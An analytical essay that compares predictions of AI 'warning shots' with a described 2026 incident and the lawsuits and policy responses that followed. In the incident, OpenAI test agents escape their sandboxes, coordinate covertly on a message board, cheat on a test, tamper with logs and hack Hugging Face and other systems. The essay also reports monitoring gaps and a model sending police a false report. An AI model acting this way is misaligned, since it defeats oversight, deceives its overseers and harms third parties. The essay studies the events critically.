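Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, doubt that even a clear incident would bring a good response. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI weak enough to fail in public is probably too weak to teach people about superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies could say they needed to build better AI to defend against the next one. They also cite COVID-19. Scientists still disagree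 about whether the virus leaked from a laboratory, but the possibility alone might have been enough to end research that makes viruses more dangerous. Most of that research was continuing in August 2025.

They accept that a shock can produce a drastic response if someone has one ready. American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as their opportunity, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. A small AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way. But a response that politicians prepared for another purpose may not fit the event. Birkland thought this had happened when Congress moved FEMA into the Department of Homeland Security.

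David Krueger, an AI researcher, argues in "Warning Shots: A Theory" that action need not wait for a disaster. Politicians could wait for most accidents to happen before acting because their own lives were not at risk. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, and a smaller one might not come first. Krueger expects leaders who understand this to take AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. The essay's closest precedent is nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had exploded one.

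That precedent supports only part of the argument. The governments that acted before the first explosion did so by building the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but could not agree on the details. Personal danger was not enough to make officials prepare adequately in New Orleans either. City officials lived behind the levees, yet they never found enough drivers for the city's buses. Krueger could answer that those officials had cars and could leave, while nobody could escape a disaster that killed everyone.

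Hurricane Ivan in 2004 is the best example from Louisiana of a near miss that led to change. It did so because the evacuation traffic jams were obvious and the state could fix them itself. If AI is similar, an incident should lead to change when its cause is obvious and someone has both a remedy and the power to apply it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The main outside account of the attack comes from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two of its employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated a hack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

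OpenAI had put each agent in a separate sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. About 1,200 agents still used the message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). Within four hours they had worked out how to cheat on every part of the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language summary from Argentina's defence university, puts the total at more than 70,000 messages and files, and the number of these agents that joined the attack at about 700.

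OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. It announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July.

The nonprofits' court filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists several other incidents that newspapers and broadcasters reported over the following months. OpenAI's agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and got into an Australian government health database. A model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic sent the Philadelphia police a false report.

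There are no reports that the Hugging Face attack injured anyone. It did far less damage than a national emergency, so it would probably count as "deviation", the mildest category in the ranking that Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025.

### How well did earlier descriptions match?

The closest description came from METR itself, which before the attack had published a 320-page report on the risks from the most advanced AI, backed by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR found that agents could secretly start limited "rogue deployments", roughly meaning that they ran without their developer's permission. The agents often cheated to raise their scores and exploited gaps in monitoring, but their schemes did not withstand thorough investigation.

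The table compares that report and two passages from 2025 with the attack, item by item, as with the predictions for Katrina.

| | AI 2027 | Yudkowsky and Soares | METR's earlier report | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | An agent might be able to escape and hack into servers | AIs try harder to escape, and get better at it | Agents can start limited rogue deployments | Hundreds of agents get out and hack another company |
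| Purpose | To survive and copy itself, if it wanted to | Not given | Agents often cheat for higher scores | Agents want a test to accept their cheats |
| Detection | The company's safety team discovers the ability | Not given | Monitoring has gaps | The victim tells the company |
| Public reaction | Not given | "It won't be news" | Not given | News coverage, investigations and lawsuits |

METR's report matches the attack on behaviour, purpose and detection. But it partly recorded what agents were already doing in tests, which makes it more like an inspection of the levees than a hurricane forecast. METR also later investigated the attack, and investigators may more readily notice what they already expect. But the basic facts do not depend on METR, because OpenAI disclosed the break-in before METR's investigators published anything.

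*AI 2027* described an ability and placed its discovery in January 2027, six months after OpenAI's agents used a similar one in a real attack. The attack went further than this passage, though for a more mundane reason. OpenAI's agents were cheating on a test, while the agent in the story might have wanted to survive.

Yudkowsky and Soares correctly predicted that AIs would make more competent attempts to escape, but they were wrong that nobody would treat these attempts as news. They also wrote that once an attempt worked, it would be too late, but OpenAI's agents did escape and it was not too late. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they meant a far more capable AI trying to escape permanently. That is a fair reading of the passage, but it makes the prediction harder to test.

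Neither of the 2025 passages mentions a crowd of agents organising themselves on a message board although their developer had kept them apart. This may be the equivalent of the weak floodwalls in New Orleans, which most forecasters had also missed. The incident surprised even a specialist. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

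*Preparing for a warning shot*, which was online by April 2026, made a more general prediction, that a public AI failure that people survived was more likely than early writers on AI safety had thought. Those writers had often assumed that AI would seem fine until people lost control of it. The paper argued that this had become less plausible, partly because companies keep changing their models and partly because a model can be excellent at one task and poor at the next. The argument has held up well so far, but it is not specific enough to score.

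Passages chosen after the event are more likely to match it by luck. But luck is a poor explanation for the agreement with METR's findings, which were specific and came from tests of real systems.

### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The central allegation in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta has yet to prove this or the complaint's other allegations.

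Bonta cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. These show that it knew about the general danger, but not that it expected its own agents to attack anyone that summer. Bonta's more damaging allegation is that in the weeks just before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

The "or" matters because employees who saw the signs and carried on would have taken a known risk, while employees who missed them would have been monitoring their agents badly. The White House's defence after Katrina fell between the two, since it had received a FEMA official's report of a broken levee but did not treat it as confirmed until the next morning. Bonta dropped the distinction in a public newsletter a few days after suing, where he said OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The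 News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Any of these incidents that happened before July would be strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected another, while later ones would show only that the danger had continued.

OpenAI's reassurances may hurt it more in court than its warnings. California is suing the company under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, accusing it of misleading people as well as endangering them. According to Bonta, OpenAI told the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but broke its own internal policies. The Army Corps of Engineers had likewise acknowledged the danger to New Orleans while promising Category 3 protection. Unlike the Corps, OpenAI is a private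 company and lacks the federal immunities that ended most of the Katrina lawsuits.

Bonta objects to calling the agents "rogue". At a press conference, he said that OpenAI could not blame its machines and that responsibility lay with the people who build and run them (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Officials who fail in a hurricane can blame part of the damage on the weather, but OpenAI built the agents, decided how to test them and ran the computers they escaped from.

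OpenAI says California has singled it out. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesperson, said every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack and had strengthened its safeguards.

Pusateri's reply supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable if the labs had identified the problem before July, but it suggests that the whole industry was surprised if they found it only afterwards. Common practice is also an incomplete defence in American law. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a gale because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, even though most other owners did not supply radios either.

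The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He alleges that the company has handed over little except public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively and will continue to. Senate investigators made a complaint similar to Bonta's about the White House after Katrina.

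### Company leaders' warnings as evidence

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a broader suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop all five from developing or releasing new AI models. Like Bonta, they rely on California's unfair competition law. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, including computer systems. They also say that dealing with these threats has taken money and time from their other work.

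Their complaint opens with the Hugging Face attack and then quotes the companies' own leaders. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon". The complaint also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The nonprofits say the defendants are "not wrong" about these dangers.

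Anthropic had given the newest of these warnings two days earlier, in a filing for its planned sale of shares. It told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry might be able to cover. Companies must disclose serious risks to investors, so this warning is harder to dismiss as advertising than a remark in an interview.

The quotations are good evidence that the companies knew people feared a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence about the attack itself. A warning that AI could kill everyone does not help an engineer predict that agents will break out of a particular test, just as the Red Cross's estimate of up to 100,000 deaths in New Orleans did not describe the soil under the 17th Street Canal. The nonprofits connect the July attack to the feared catastrophe by arguing that it is "just the beginning" and that today's systems are the weakest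 the companies will ever have. The attack is evidence only of what today's systems can do, and the rest of that argument is a forecast.

Katrina's flood victims sued for compensation after losing their homes, while the nonprofits are suing to prevent a disaster. The nonprofits do not have to prove what caused a catastrophe, but they must persuade a judge that predictions justify stopping a large industry.

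If the quotations help the nonprofits win, company leaders may become more careful about what they say. Corps engineers exposed their agency to little legal risk in 2002 when they told reporters that thousands might drown. Executives at AI companies lack that protection, and a ruling that punished them for candour would leave the public with fewer warnings. A court could reduce this problem by giving more weight to what a company did about a danger than to how often its leaders mentioned it.

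### What governments did

The clearest responses to the attack came from the states. California's investigation and lawsuit are explicitly about it. A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded more openness from OpenAI, citing the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement states that OpenAI "released" the model in July, but according to California's more precise account, the agents were running on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing.

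By November, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to children and other users, Boone reported. Their attorneys general therefore had lawyers who knew the company and a reason to distrust it. This fits the campaigners' argument that an incident has the most effect on people who are ready for it, although the earlier suits were about chatbots rather than loss of control.

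The attack is harder to connect to federal policy. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Donald Trump. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The dates alone do not show that the attack led to the accord, and people had been proposing outside audits for years, although such audits are a natural response to a company's failure to notice an attack by its own agents.

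The accord also left the companies with much of the responsibility. In mid-November Swenson wrote that Congress had not regulated AI, and that Trump had so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, though he was open to more guardrails. The Democrats had just won back Congress and were stressing the need for regulation. Their victory is poor evidence of how voters felt about the attack, because people vote on many issues. Measuring the attack's effect on public opinion would require polls that asked similar groups the same question before and after 21 July.

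The response to the Hugging Face attack has been much smaller than the reforms after Katrina, but the attack also did much less harm. The response therefore doesn't show whether a government would do more after an AI incident that killed a thousand people, or whether its actions would be useful.

### Finding the cause

Yudkowsky and Soares had another reason to doubt that warning shots would help. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and redesign it. They argued that AI companies can only retrain a misbehaving model until it misbehaves less often, because nobody can explain in detail what went wrong inside it.

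The floodwalls in New Orleans were more like Apollo 1, since engineers could work out why they had failed and build different ones.

METR has called for something similar in AI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to establish which models were involved in an incident, what safeguards were running, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers would then look for the training that encouraged the behaviour and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

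Such an investigation depends on evidence that the company holds. Krueger has questioned whether the logs are enough to support firm conclusions and whether anyone could have altered them. The second question is reasonable, since the agents had tried to tamper with logs during the attack. Krueger is also uneasy about how much OpenAI has used AI to help investigate its own AI. Wijk and colleagues reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. METR's team had six days, and METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.
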